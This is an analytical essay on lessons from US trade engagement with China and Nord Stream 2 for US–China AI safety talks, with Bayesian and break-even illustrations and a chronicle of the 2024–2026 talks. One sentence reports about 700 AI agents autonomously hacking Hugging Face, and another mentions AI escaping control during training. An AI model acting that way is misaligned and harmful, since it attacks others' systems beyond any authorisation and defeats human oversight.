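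Robert Rubin, Clinton's economic adviser, made a more damaging admission in the same transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Tony Lake* (1994). He said that senior officials had "agreed from the beginning" that withdrawing China's trade status did not make sense. Beijing had good reason to suspect this. Davis recounts that when Christopher visited in March 1994, Premier Li Peng told him that American executives had described their lobbying against the conditions. The threat may still have achieved something, since Lake credited it with the release of Wang Juntao, a well-known dissident.

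Dropping the link was a kind of revision. Clinton had tried a threat for a year, judged the results too small and changed his method, but he set no test for the new method. When a reporter asked what timetable and standards he would use to decide whether it was working, Clinton explained why China was moving slowly and said he did not want his human rights agenda "hobbled by timetables which may be artificial". Lake suggested judging the approach in a year or two. But Clinton had also confirmed that he would no longer have to certify progress on human rights, so no official would be required to make a finding at that point.

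### What replaced the yearly review

The yearly renewal continued until 2001, but it was less of a check than it seemed. China kept its status unless both houses of Congress voted against it within sixty days, and the president could veto that vote. The House voted to end China's status in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate never did. After Clinton's reversal in 1994, a House resolution to end it lost 356 to 75. Later attempts won somewhat more votes but also failed.

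A law of October 2000 allowed the president to end the review by granting China permanent normal trade relations once it joined the WTO, which it did in December 2001. WTO members have to give each other normal tariffs without conditions, so the United States could not both keep the review and get the full benefit of China's entry. The House approved the change by 237 votes to 197. Congress acknowledged the failure in the law's opening findings, which the U.S. Code's *United States-China Relations* (2011) reproduces. It recorded that China had failed to cooperate in carrying out the 1992 agreement on prison labor, which had been one of Clinton's two binding conditions, and quoted the State Department's judgment that China's poor human rights record had "deteriorated markedly" during 1999.

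Members of Congress who worried about giving up the review got monitoring bodies and safeguards in exchange, some in the law and some in the terms on which China joined the WTO.

| Replacement | What it could do | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional-Executive Commission on China | Report on human rights and the rule of law | Yearly reports; members sponsored a 2021 law against forced-labor imports |
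| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Report on security and recommend action | Yearly recommendations, many without result |
| WTO transitional review | Question China about its commitments | Eight yearly reviews and a final one in 2011; no penalties |
| Special import safeguard | Restrict a surging Chinese import | Seven petitions, five findings of harm, relief once |
| Textile safeguard | Impose temporary quotas | Quotas in 2003 and 2004, then negotiated limits until the end of 2008 |

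The special import safeguard, Section 421, had the most legal force. An American industry could petition the International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency. If the agency found that Chinese imports were disrupting the market, the president had to provide relief unless the cost to the economy would clearly exceed the benefit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Tire Imports*, the agency found disruption in four of the first six cases, and President George W. Bush refused relief in all four. The first relief came in 2009, when President Obama imposed a tariff on tires that began at 35 percent. The safeguard expired in 2013.

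The GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2005), by Congress's auditors, explains the early refusals. The House committee responsible had intended a finding of disruption to create a presumption in favor of relief, but a court held that the president still had broad discretion. In the three refusals the auditors studied, Bush argued, among other things, that other countries would fill the gap if he restricted Chinese goods. He may well have been right each time, but under the ordinary safeguard, which generally applies to every country's goods, presidents had granted relief every time the agency had recommended it since 1988.

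In textiles, by contrast, the United States imposed quotas on Chinese products such as bras, dressing gowns and socks (Congressional Research Service, 2005). China later agreed to limit its textile exports more broadly, and no American producer asked for relief after that, according to the GAO. Officials' willingness to impose quotas seems to have led to the agreement.

The WTO review carried no penalty. WTO minutes show that China's terms of entry set almost no procedures for it, and one early legal study is titled *Monitor With No Teeth*. At the last session, in November 2011, the American ambassador, Michael Punke, praised the tariff cuts and legal changes of China's first five years as a member. He then described five years of growing state intervention and said that China seemed to be "embracing state capitalism more strongly each year". In the same speech, *Remarks By United States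 Ambassador To The World Trade Organization Michael Punke* (2011), he urged China to reconsider its path but announced no consequence if it did not. The United States had a stronger tool in the WTO's ordinary dispute procedure, which it had used against China twelve times, but that procedure dealt with particular breaches, not the direction of the economy.

The two commissions could only report and recommend. In late 2024 the security commission made 32 recommendations, including that Congress repeal China's permanent normal trade relations status. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg observed in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that the government often does not act on the commission's advice. It sometimes does, as in 2025, when President Trump ended the duty exemption for small parcels from China, which the commission had also recommended.

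Safeguards and a human rights commission replaced the yearly review. The safeguards could change tariffs, but only in response to surges of imports, and the commission had no power over trade. No official now had a duty to change anything if China failed to become freer.

### Nord Stream 2 after Crimea

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, EU governments set a test for ending one part of their response, the economic sanctions. In March 2015 they agreed to keep these sanctions until all sides had carried out the Minsk ceasefire agreements for eastern Ukraine. The sanctions would lapse every six months unless every member government voted to extend them, and the governments kept extending them.

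They set no such condition for new gas projects, and the agreement to build Nord Stream 2 followed that September. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, described the pipeline as primarily a business project, which made Russia's conduct seem irrelevant. In April 2018, after German authorities had issued their permits, she acknowledged that it was also political and said that Ukraine must remain a transit route for gas. Russia and Ukraine signed a five-year transit contract at the end of 2019. The German government let construction continue even after a German military laboratory found in 2020 that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a nerve agent, and the only long interruption came from American sanctions.

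In July 2021, when the pipeline was nearly finished, Germany accepted two explicit conditions. In a joint statement with Washington, it promised to act if Russia used energy as a weapon or committed further aggression against Ukraine. Gazprom's nearly empty German storage that autumn arguably met the first condition, but Russia was still delivering the gas it had contracted to supply, and Berlin did not act. The second condition was more clearly met on February 21, 2022, when Russia recognized two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent states. Scholz halted approval of the pipeline the next day, though he might have done so without the 2021 statement, because an invasion was plainly close.

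### Weighing the explanations

Business interests clearly mattered in Washington. Hung's *The periphery in the making of globalization* (2021) argues that the Chinese state helped bring about Clinton's reversal. The Marxist Sociology Blog's *Disintegrating US-China Economic Symbiosis and the New Inter-Imperial Rivalry* (2020) describes how Beijing promised business to politically influential companies such as AT&T and Caterpillar, which then lobbied against the conditions. Chi-hung Wei gives more weight to persuasion by a coalition that favored renewal, and Lake denied that pressure had decided the matter. Lobbying and persuasion are compatible explanations, since companies with a stake in the outcome can also have good arguments.

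*The U.S.-China Trade War and Policy Resilience* (Ashbee and Hurst, 2023) reports that two large business groups spent an estimated $10 million campaigning for permanent trade status in 2000, against about $2 million by labor. The timing of the policy's end also supports the explanation that business backing had kept it in place. By early 2017, 80 percent of the companies that answered an American Chamber of Commerce survey in China felt less welcome there than before, and few of them were ready to defend the old policy when the Trump administration attacked it. China had by then been failing the political test for more than two decades, but that had not ended the policy. Job losses in American factories and fear of China's growing power also contributed to its end.

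Lobbying explains why leaders wanted to keep trading, but the lack of deadlines better explains why they could do so without accounting for the failed prediction. Clinton said in 1994 that the "long run" would prove him right, which set no date for judging whether the prediction had failed.

Leaders also changed what they said the policy was for. Steinmeier had once hoped that partnership would modernize Russia. By February 2021, as Germany's president, he was defending energy trade as almost the last bridge between Russia and Europe. After the invasion he called his support for Nord Stream 2 a mistake. Merkel said in 2022 that she had never expected trade to change Putin. If so, the annexation of Crimea should have prompted a new argument for the pipeline, one that rested on other grounds and addressed its effect on Ukraine's security.

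Ashbee and Hurst distinguish between two kinds of social or political aims that governments often add to trade deals to win votes. Some become specific, enforceable terms, while others remain hopes that nobody can measure. They place the promise of a freer China in the second group. Such promises help a law pass, but when they fail, the law loses supporters and opponents can quote the promises against it. On this account, the lack of revision only delayed the reckoning until an administration arrived that wanted to overturn the policy for its own reasons.

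Reversing the bet would have been costly, and the cost kept rising. American imports from China grew from about $42 billion in 1995 to over $196 billion in 2004, so a return to the old tariffs would have hurt more each year. In Germany, every section of pipe laid on the seabed made cancellation more expensive. But cost cannot be the whole answer, because by January 2020 the United States had put extra tariffs on about three-quarters of its imports from China. Cost explains why presidents avoided the most drastic penalty, but not why they prepared so few smaller ones.

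Defenders reply that engagement was serving other aims well, and that a policy with several aims can be worth keeping after one of them fails. This is right in principle, and the record partly supports it. China pledged to end nuclear cooperation with Iran in 1997, three years after Clinton dropped the human rights conditions, and it cut tariffs substantially after joining the WTO. Withdrawing normal trade status in 1994 might well have done more harm than good. But the reply would be stronger if officials had recorded that liberalization was not happening and then shown that the other benefits justified the policy without it. They also responded weakly when market reform, which mattered greatly to them, began to slip, even though Punke had clear evidence of this in 2011.

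There was no agreed consequence for failing a test, which probably explains more than the other causes because it allowed them to operate. Companies will always lobby and leaders will always prefer to wait, and in 1994 and 2015 they could do so without breaking a rule.

### What a review needs

A review can change a policy only if the government has decided beforehand what it will do if the finding is bad, and is willing to do it. Christopher's review was thorough enough to produce an honest finding, but Clinton's own advisers thought the penalty behind it was unreasonable. The textile quotas were a small enough penalty to use. Similarly, the fund that paid for China's CFC phaseout could withhold one year's money without ending the program.

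Whether a policy gets revised also depends on what happens if nobody acts. China kept its trade status unless two-thirds of both houses of Congress voted to override the president, whereas the EU's sanctions on Russia expired unless governments renewed them. An expiry rule makes those who want to continue a policy defend it. It can also soften policy, since a single government could have ended the sanctions by refusing to vote for them. For a trade benefit, the same rule would have required Congress to approve each renewal.

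Whoever decides whether to act on the evidence should not be free to ignore it. Under Section 421, an independent agency made the finding, but a president with many other interests decided whether to act on it. Some discretion is necessary, because a crisis like the one over North Korea can make a planned penalty unwise. A president could still waive the penalty for a limited time, but would have to publish a reason and set a new date for the decision.

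Finally, reviewers need evidence that the other government cannot suppress. Punke reported that Chinese regulators had threatened to withhold approvals from foreign companies that complained or helped their own governments bring trade cases. A review that relies on such companies will miss some problems, and it may miss more of them where the intimidation is most effective.

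## How much does the trade record tell us about AI?

China's politics did not become freer, but that does not prove that opening trade was a bad decision, or that engaging China on AI would be one. People easily confuse the quality of a decision with its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. A replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found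 the bias again.

Past outcomes are still useful for making similar decisions in the future. Baron and Hershey give the example of a deck with an unknown share of red cards, where each draw helps you predict the next. The trade record can likewise inform AI policy, but only to the extent that trade policy and AI policy depend on the same things.

### What would have happened otherwise

Calling engagement a mistake implies that another policy would have turned out better, which nobody can observe. Johnston notes that critics seldom spell out their alternative history, in which the United States starts containing China two decades earlier and is safer today. He thinks a worse outcome is at least as plausible. The Communist Party would still rule China, but the country would be poorer and more militarized, with no stake in world markets, and it might have actively helped the North Korean and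 Iranian nuclear programs.

In *What Went Wrong?*, Steinberg (2020) considers what might have happened if the United States had made different decisions about China. Harsher sanctions after the Tiananmen killings might have pushed China's leaders to reform, weakened the economy until the Party fell, or made China openly hostile much sooner. He considers the last outcome the most likely, because the leaders' deliberations show that they would accept isolation to keep power. He thinks the United States could almost certainly have obtained somewhat better terms for China's WTO entry by holding out, since China resumed negotiations after Washington rejected its April 1999 offer. Overall, he thinks different decisions could have improved economic relations the most and human rights the least.

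Steinberg was Clinton's deputy national security adviser during the WTO negotiations, so he is partly judging his own work. He argues that nobody can show a tougher policy would have gone better, but by the same reasoning, nobody can show it would have gone worse.

The alternatives to engagement also changed over time. The China scholar Orville Schell, whom the Modern War Institute quotes, defends the original opening by arguing that "the alternative in 1972 was an ongoing Cold War, perhaps even a hot war". That argument is a strong defense of Nixon's decision but a much weaker defense of the one in 2000, when Congress could have kept its yearly review of China's trade status.

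Chance also makes the record harder to judge. In Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018), the China analyst Jude Blanchette points out that Li Keqiang might have beaten Xi Jinping in the 2007 succession contest, and he warns against concluding that Xi's path was the only one possible. But he adds that China under Li would not necessarily have been democratic or liberal, and he dates the Party's change of course to the mid-2000s, before Xi took over. Bad luck may explain why China became as repressive as it did, but it is a weaker explanation for why China didn't become free. A policy that depended on the right man winning an internal party contest was never very likely to work.

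### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The numbers in this illustration are hypothetical.

Suppose that in 2000 someone thought there was a 0.5 chance that the trade mechanism was strong, meaning that trade usually liberalizes a country like China within about 25 years. If the mechanism is strong, the chance of seeing no liberalization in that time is 0.3. If it is weak, the chance is 0.9. After 25 years without liberalization, the belief that the mechanism is strong should be:

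(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25

In a hypothetical group of 200 such countries, the mechanism is strong in 100 and weak in the other 100. If 30 of the countries with a strong mechanism and 90 of those with a weak one stay unfree, the mechanism is strong in only 30 of the 120 countries that stay unfree.

The result depends on the inputs:

| Belief before | Chance of no liberalization if strong | Chance if weak | Belief after |
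|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

Reasonable people can disagree about the same history because they start with different levels of confidence in the theory, and someone who began at 0.8 still ends above one half. The result also depends on how confidently the theory predicted change. Rowen's version confidently predicted it by a specific date, so the probability of seeing no change if that version were true might be about 0.1, and its failure should leave it with little credibility. Someone who thought only that trade improved the odds a little could use 0.6 and would lose much less confidence, but that person also had a weaker argument to offer Congress in 2000.

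The evidence in the last row of the table can't help us tell a strong mechanism from a weak one, because it is equally likely under both. Clinton appealed to this kind of evidence when he said that both tolerance and repression of the internet would show trade working. *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, in The National Interest, does the same in its subtitle, "It just hasn't succeeded yet."

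The 0.9 figure for a weak mechanism is probably not just hindsight, because Mann described this outcome in 2007. But it was only one of three scenarios he considered, according to Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018).

The figure of 0.3 for a strong mechanism is easier to dispute. Most unfree countries stay unfree for decades whatever their trade policy, which is a reason for a higher number and a smaller update. A country that was unfree in 2015 was always likely to be unfree in 2020, so it is also wrong to count Rowen's missed deadlines of 2015, 2020 and 2025 as three separate failures. Doing so would cut the belief in a strong mechanism from 0.5 to below 0.04.

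### How much another policy should inherit

A different mechanism should inherit only part of this update. Suppose that an AI policy has a 0.6 chance of working if the trade mechanism is strong and a 0.4 chance if it is weak, perhaps because both need some cooperation from the same government. Before the trade evidence, the AI policy's chance of success was 0.5. Afterward it is:

(0.25 × 0.6) + (0.75 × 0.4) = 0.45

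Belief in the trade mechanism fell by 25 points, but belief in the AI policy falls by only 5. The second fall equals the first multiplied by the gap between the two conditional chances, here 0.2. The gap would be zero if the mechanisms had nothing in common and 1 if they were identical, in which case belief in the AI policy would also drop to 0.25. This assumes that China's failure to liberalize bears on the AI policy only through what it shows about trade. Someone who thinks it also shows the Party's character should lower their belief in the policy by more than 5 points.

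How far the trade record applies to an AI policy depends on which steps the two policies share. Trade was supposed to lead the Party to accept limits on its own power, and most of the discouraging evidence should also apply to an AI policy that relies on the same outcome. An agreement to exchange warnings about accidents needs Chinese officials to see an advantage in giving and receiving them, and the trade record contains little evidence about that.

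### When a low chance of success is enough

A policy that will probably fail can still be worth trying. Let *p* be its chance of success, B the gain if it succeeds and C the loss if it fails, both measured against the best alternative policy. On average the policy does more good than harm if:

p × B − (1 − p) × C > 0

Multiplying this out gives p × (B + C) > C, so the break-even probability is:

p = C / (B + C)

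Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the original medical version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. The two expressions are equal when H replaces C. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* explains that a doctor may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, because delay can kill, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* sets this threshold within Bayesian decision theory, in which the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss given the current probability of disease.

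A series of expert meetings might be worth 100 units if it prevented a serious accident and waste 2 units of time and money if it failed. Its break-even probability of success is 2/102, or about 2 percent. Transferring a sensitive technology might also gain 100 units if it worked, but if it failed it would permanently strengthen a rival's military, a loss of 300 units. The transfer therefore needs a 75 percent chance of success to break even. At the 0.45 probability from the earlier illustration, the meetings are worth holding and the transfer isn't worth making. Both decisions stay the same at the lower figure of 0.25.

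Reversibility matters because it limits C. If a failing policy loses 10 units a year for ten years, C is 100, and with a B of 100 the policy needs a 50 percent chance of success to break even. If officials could recognize the failure and stop after two years, C would be 20 and the break-even probability about 17 percent. C falls only if they do stop, and the governments behind the trade bet and Nord Stream 2 were slow to do so. Stopping early can also end a policy that was about to work.

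The defenders of trade can use the formula to make their best argument. If trade had enough other benefits, such as cheaper goods and Chinese help against nuclear proliferation, then trading with a China that stayed authoritarian was still better than not trading. In that case C was negative, and the bet was worth making however unlikely liberalization was. Critics count different things in C, including lost factory jobs and the military that Chinese growth paid for, so they disagree with the defenders only partly about whether trade frees countries.

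The formula is also easy to abuse. If B is the prevention of a catastrophe worth 10,000 units, the break-even point is about 3 percent even for the technology transfer, and almost any proposal presented as a safety measure would pass. When B is large, people should ask whether a policy with a lower C could achieve the same gain, because B and C are measured against the best alternative, not against doing nothing.

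### Trade and AI compared

| | Trade-for-liberalization bet | AI engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A freer political system | Safer conduct on particular risks |
| Mechanism | Growth, a middle class, open information | Shared knowledge, warnings and common tests; for chips, dependence |
| Actors | Millions of firms and one ruling party | Perhaps two dozen leading developers and the same ruling party |
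| Speed | Decades | Months to a few years |
| Verifiability | Outsiders can see elections, courts and prisoners | Training and testing happen out of sight |
| Reversibility | Tariffs can return, at a rising cost | Talks can stop at once; knowledge and delivered chips stay with the recipient |
| Rival's ability to counter | High: the Party took the growth and blocked the politics | High where benefits come first; lower where both sides must act together |

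The difference in aim favors AI engagement, because a government can make its AI systems less likely to cause an accident without giving up power. But the American and Chinese aims overlap less than the word "safety" suggests. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) describes an American debate between safety and speed and a Chinese one mainly between political control and speed. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of six kinds of AI risk. The first was political security, including the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. Some Chinese scientists and officials do work on the risk of losing control of advanced systems, but Lee finds that they have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Chinese leaders could sincerely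 agree to "human control" of AI and mean control by the Party.

The speed of AI development has mixed effects. A policy that should produce results within two years can fail visibly while the officials who chose it are still in office, which was never true of the bet on trade with authoritarian states. But developers now replace their leading models within months, so a test that two governments spend three years negotiating may apply to systems nobody uses any more.

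AI development is harder to verify than the outcomes in the trade record. Anyone could see that China held no competitive elections, and scientists in South Korea could detect a banned chemical from factories hundreds of miles away. Nobody has a comparable way to detect a training run in a private data center, and it is even harder to tell whether its operators took a safety test seriously. The CFC phaseout and the nuclear pledges lasted partly because outsiders could check them. An AI agreement that nobody can check would lack one of the few things the successes had in common.

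### Can AI cooperation succeed where trade tools failed?

In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, argues that the trade record can tell us about AI. He uses the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for economic pressure to work. The state applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and the concession demanded must be small enough for the target to accept. Andrade finds that American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. Several American chipmakers earned more in China than at home, China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, and Beijing would not give up technological self-sufficiency. Companies also found ways around the rules. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage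 points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as firms bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead.

He thinks AI is different because so few organizations, perhaps two dozen across both countries, hold the most advanced models and the chips to train them. Governments can deal with their chief executives individually. The bodies that set technical standards are still young. Once engineers from both countries agree on how to measure a dangerous capability, he writes, "no firm can transship its way around the specification". He proposes an incident channel, common standards, and tests before release for whether a model can improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own.

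Andrade explains why restriction failed. The bet that trade would bring liberalization failed for almost the opposite reason. Companies invested, hired and traded on a huge scale, as Washington had hoped, but the Party still did not loosen its hold on politics. Involving fewer companies would not have helped. It may not help much with AI either, because a government that can summon a dozen executives to impose a rule can also get them to agree on how to evade it.

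Browne's evidence shows that restriction deserves the same scrutiny as engagement. In *The US made three bets on China. All backfired*, Browne (2025) counts the tariffs and technology curbs that began in Trump's first term as a failed bet, alongside Nixon's opening and WTO entry, because they spurred Chinese investment in homegrown technology. To show that restriction backfired, Browne would have to show that China is further ahead than it would have been with free access to American technology. The case against engagement lacks the same kind of comparison. China had announced its "Made in China 2025" plan for self-sufficiency in 2015, before those curbs, so some of the investment would have come anyway.

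The weakest part of Andrade's essay is the claim that a rule negotiated now "will bind". A company can't reroute a standard through Vietnam, but it can test a weaker version of its model, or skip the test for a system it uses internally and never releases. Regulators would have to catch this. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites a report that Chinese AI regulators enforce the rules in "selective and uneven" campaigns. The same essay gives an encouraging counterexample in China's civil nuclear industry, whose regulators are no more independent of the Party but are competent and open to international oversight.

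He also overstates what Beijing and Washington have achieved so far. He starts from the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He ranks it above every other agreement the two governments had reached on a common problem in the previous 15 years, but the 2015 hacking agreement was more detailed and came with a review process. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, another essay from China Focus, argues that official cooperation on AI governance has collapsed and that the gap between the two governments is the widest in ten years.

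Andrade himself points out limits to the argument from the small number of actors. Developers increasingly publish the weights of powerful models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter them. Two dozen actors may be the right count for the danger that an advanced system escapes control during training, but for the danger that someone uses a published model to attack a power grid, the count is closer to everyone who can download it. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic's models, after a dispute over the terms of military use, also suggests that American developers are less tied to the state than he assumes.

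His more modest idea, which he takes from aviation safety, is more convincing. He suggests that engineers should agree on measurements before governments agree on what to do about them. Joint work on measurement requires little from either side, and either can leave, so it would be worth trying even if the chance of success were small and AI were no easier to govern than trade.

### Will the same government exploit any opening?

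Critics of cooperation think that the partner matters more than the technology. In 2024 Force Distance Times predicted that in AI safety talks Beijing would offer cooperation in exchange for access to advanced American technology, sign agreements that held American companies back, break them, and then demand more for complying in future. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) likewise says that China favors arms control for AI because "Beijing intends to cheat".

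The Chinese Communist Party is the one actor common to both trade and AI, which is a serious reason to apply more of the lessons from trade to AI policy. The trade record is strong evidence that Chinese leaders will accept an economic benefit and block the political effects that outsiders hope will follow. Any AI policy that involves giving China something valuable first in the expectation of better conduct later should be judged with that in mind. But the prediction that Beijing will exploit any opening is too broad. China stopped its nuclear cooperation with Iran, and it phased out most CFCs when payment depended on results.

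The pandemic is a more troubling precedent for an incident channel than any trade dispute. In their Force Distance Times essay, de la Bruyère and Picarsic point out that Beijing withheld critical information about the virus as it began to spread. They also say that the virus probably came from a Chinese laboratory. That is disputed, but the withholding matters wherever the virus came from. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. If local officials hide an accident from their national government, that government can't report it over a hotline.

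ITIF doubts that the United States needs Chinese cooperation on AI. It argues that Congress can regulate AI at home, just as the Food and Drug Administration keeps American medicines safe without foreign help. The comparison works for products sold in the United States, because a regulator can keep a bad drug off the shelves. But no American regulator can stop a cyberattack or an engineered virus at the border if someone develops it abroad with a Chinese model.

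Suspicion of exploitation is mutual. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another American attempt to contain China. Each government therefore has reason to see the other's proposals as a trick, and goodwill is unlikely to change that.

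Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but it does not yet offer much basis for that confidence. The governments also agreed on a channel for incidents, but by mid-November they had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

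## What would US–China AI safety talks have to change to succeed?

AI safety talks succeed only if they change conduct, for example if developers test their models differently or officials warn each other of accidents they would once have hidden. A government can sign a statement without carrying it out, or set up a hotline that nobody uses. By early December 2026, the official talks between Washington and Beijing had produced several statements and an agreement to build one institution, the incident channel, but neither government had pointed to any resulting change in conduct.

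### From Geneva to Shenzhen

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a California summit in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The American team came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no date for a second meeting.

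On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made this its policy in 2022, but the statement was a change in China's public position, since China had said nothing comparable before. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a nonbinding declaration on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul.

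Biden left office without a second round of the Geneva talks, and more than two years passed before the two governments held another official dialogue on AI. Accounts differ on how much President Trump and Xi settled in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) says that the governments agreed to a new round of talks after the summit. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalize it.

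Events had made the subject more urgent. Anthropic released its Mythos model in April, and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks worried officials in both countries. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By September, Washington wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

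Trade negotiators ran the September 20 talks in New York, whereas diplomats had run the Geneva talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

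Xi visited Washington a few days later. On September 26 the two governments published statements announcing a regular AI dialogue, another exchange of views in November, and a channel for AI incidents. They also planned a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. In November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

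### The November round and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. The governments had announced no date by November 17. On November 24, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026) still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one describes that meeting as the planned dialogue.

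American officials gave different impressions of how far the talks had got. On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that the two sides had held technical-level conversations but "we don't have anything to announce on it". He said each side had heard the other's perspective (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

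The two countries had agreed to create the incident channel, but in mid-November Bessent was still describing it as something they were establishing, EconoTimes reported. Neither government had announced its staffing or procedures, said which incidents would qualify, or reported using it. Officials may have settled some of this in private, since governments often keep the details of crisis lines secret, but outsiders can't yet count the channel as a working institution.

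### Two accounts of the same meetings

The two governments' statements are the best available evidence of what they agreed, and they match less often than the headlines suggest.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
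| New York, September 2026 | Proposed incident alerts | Listed AI among the subjects, without mentioning the proposal |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next exchange by November; incident channel | "AI" dialogue, next exchange in November; incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military decisions | AI should always remain under human control |

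The nuclear statement and the incident channel are the firmest results, because both governments published them in nearly the same words. Their accounts differ on what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful about any agreement that only one side has announced.

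The understanding on military decisions is one of these. Bessent called it one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi on human control of AI in general but mentions no military agreement. Readouts can leave things out, so the omission is not a denial. But China did publish the Lima sentence, and it could easily confirm the broader one if it has accepted it.

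The September statements also came from different approaches. Washington preferred a narrow focus on safety and alerts, while Beijing had favored broad rules negotiated among many countries. A foreign reporter therefore asked China's foreign ministry whether the new mechanism reflected American thinking. In Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) ("China's foreign ministry on the China-US AI dialogue mechanism"), spokesman Guo Jiakun answers that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China is willing to keep talking to the United States. China can therefore take part in the bilateral talks without accepting that they should set the rules.

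### Exchanging information

The simplest way the talks could work is for each government to learn something useful from the other. Officials would have to describe their testing honestly and tell the other side something it did not already know, and developers would then have to change how they test. Even rivals can gain from this, because neither wants to lose control of its own models.

If the talks succeeded, a Chinese or American regulator or company might adopt a test that its country's officials first encountered there. Outsiders would probably notice, because new requirements tend to appear in published standards or in the safety reports companies release with their models. No such test has appeared so far. Bessent said he expected an exchange on testing, but China's public summary did not list one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could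 begin with non-sensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

Some former American officials also value the talks as a way to learn about China. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chow reports that she argued cutting off contact would leave Washington less able to understand China's vulnerabilities or exploit them.

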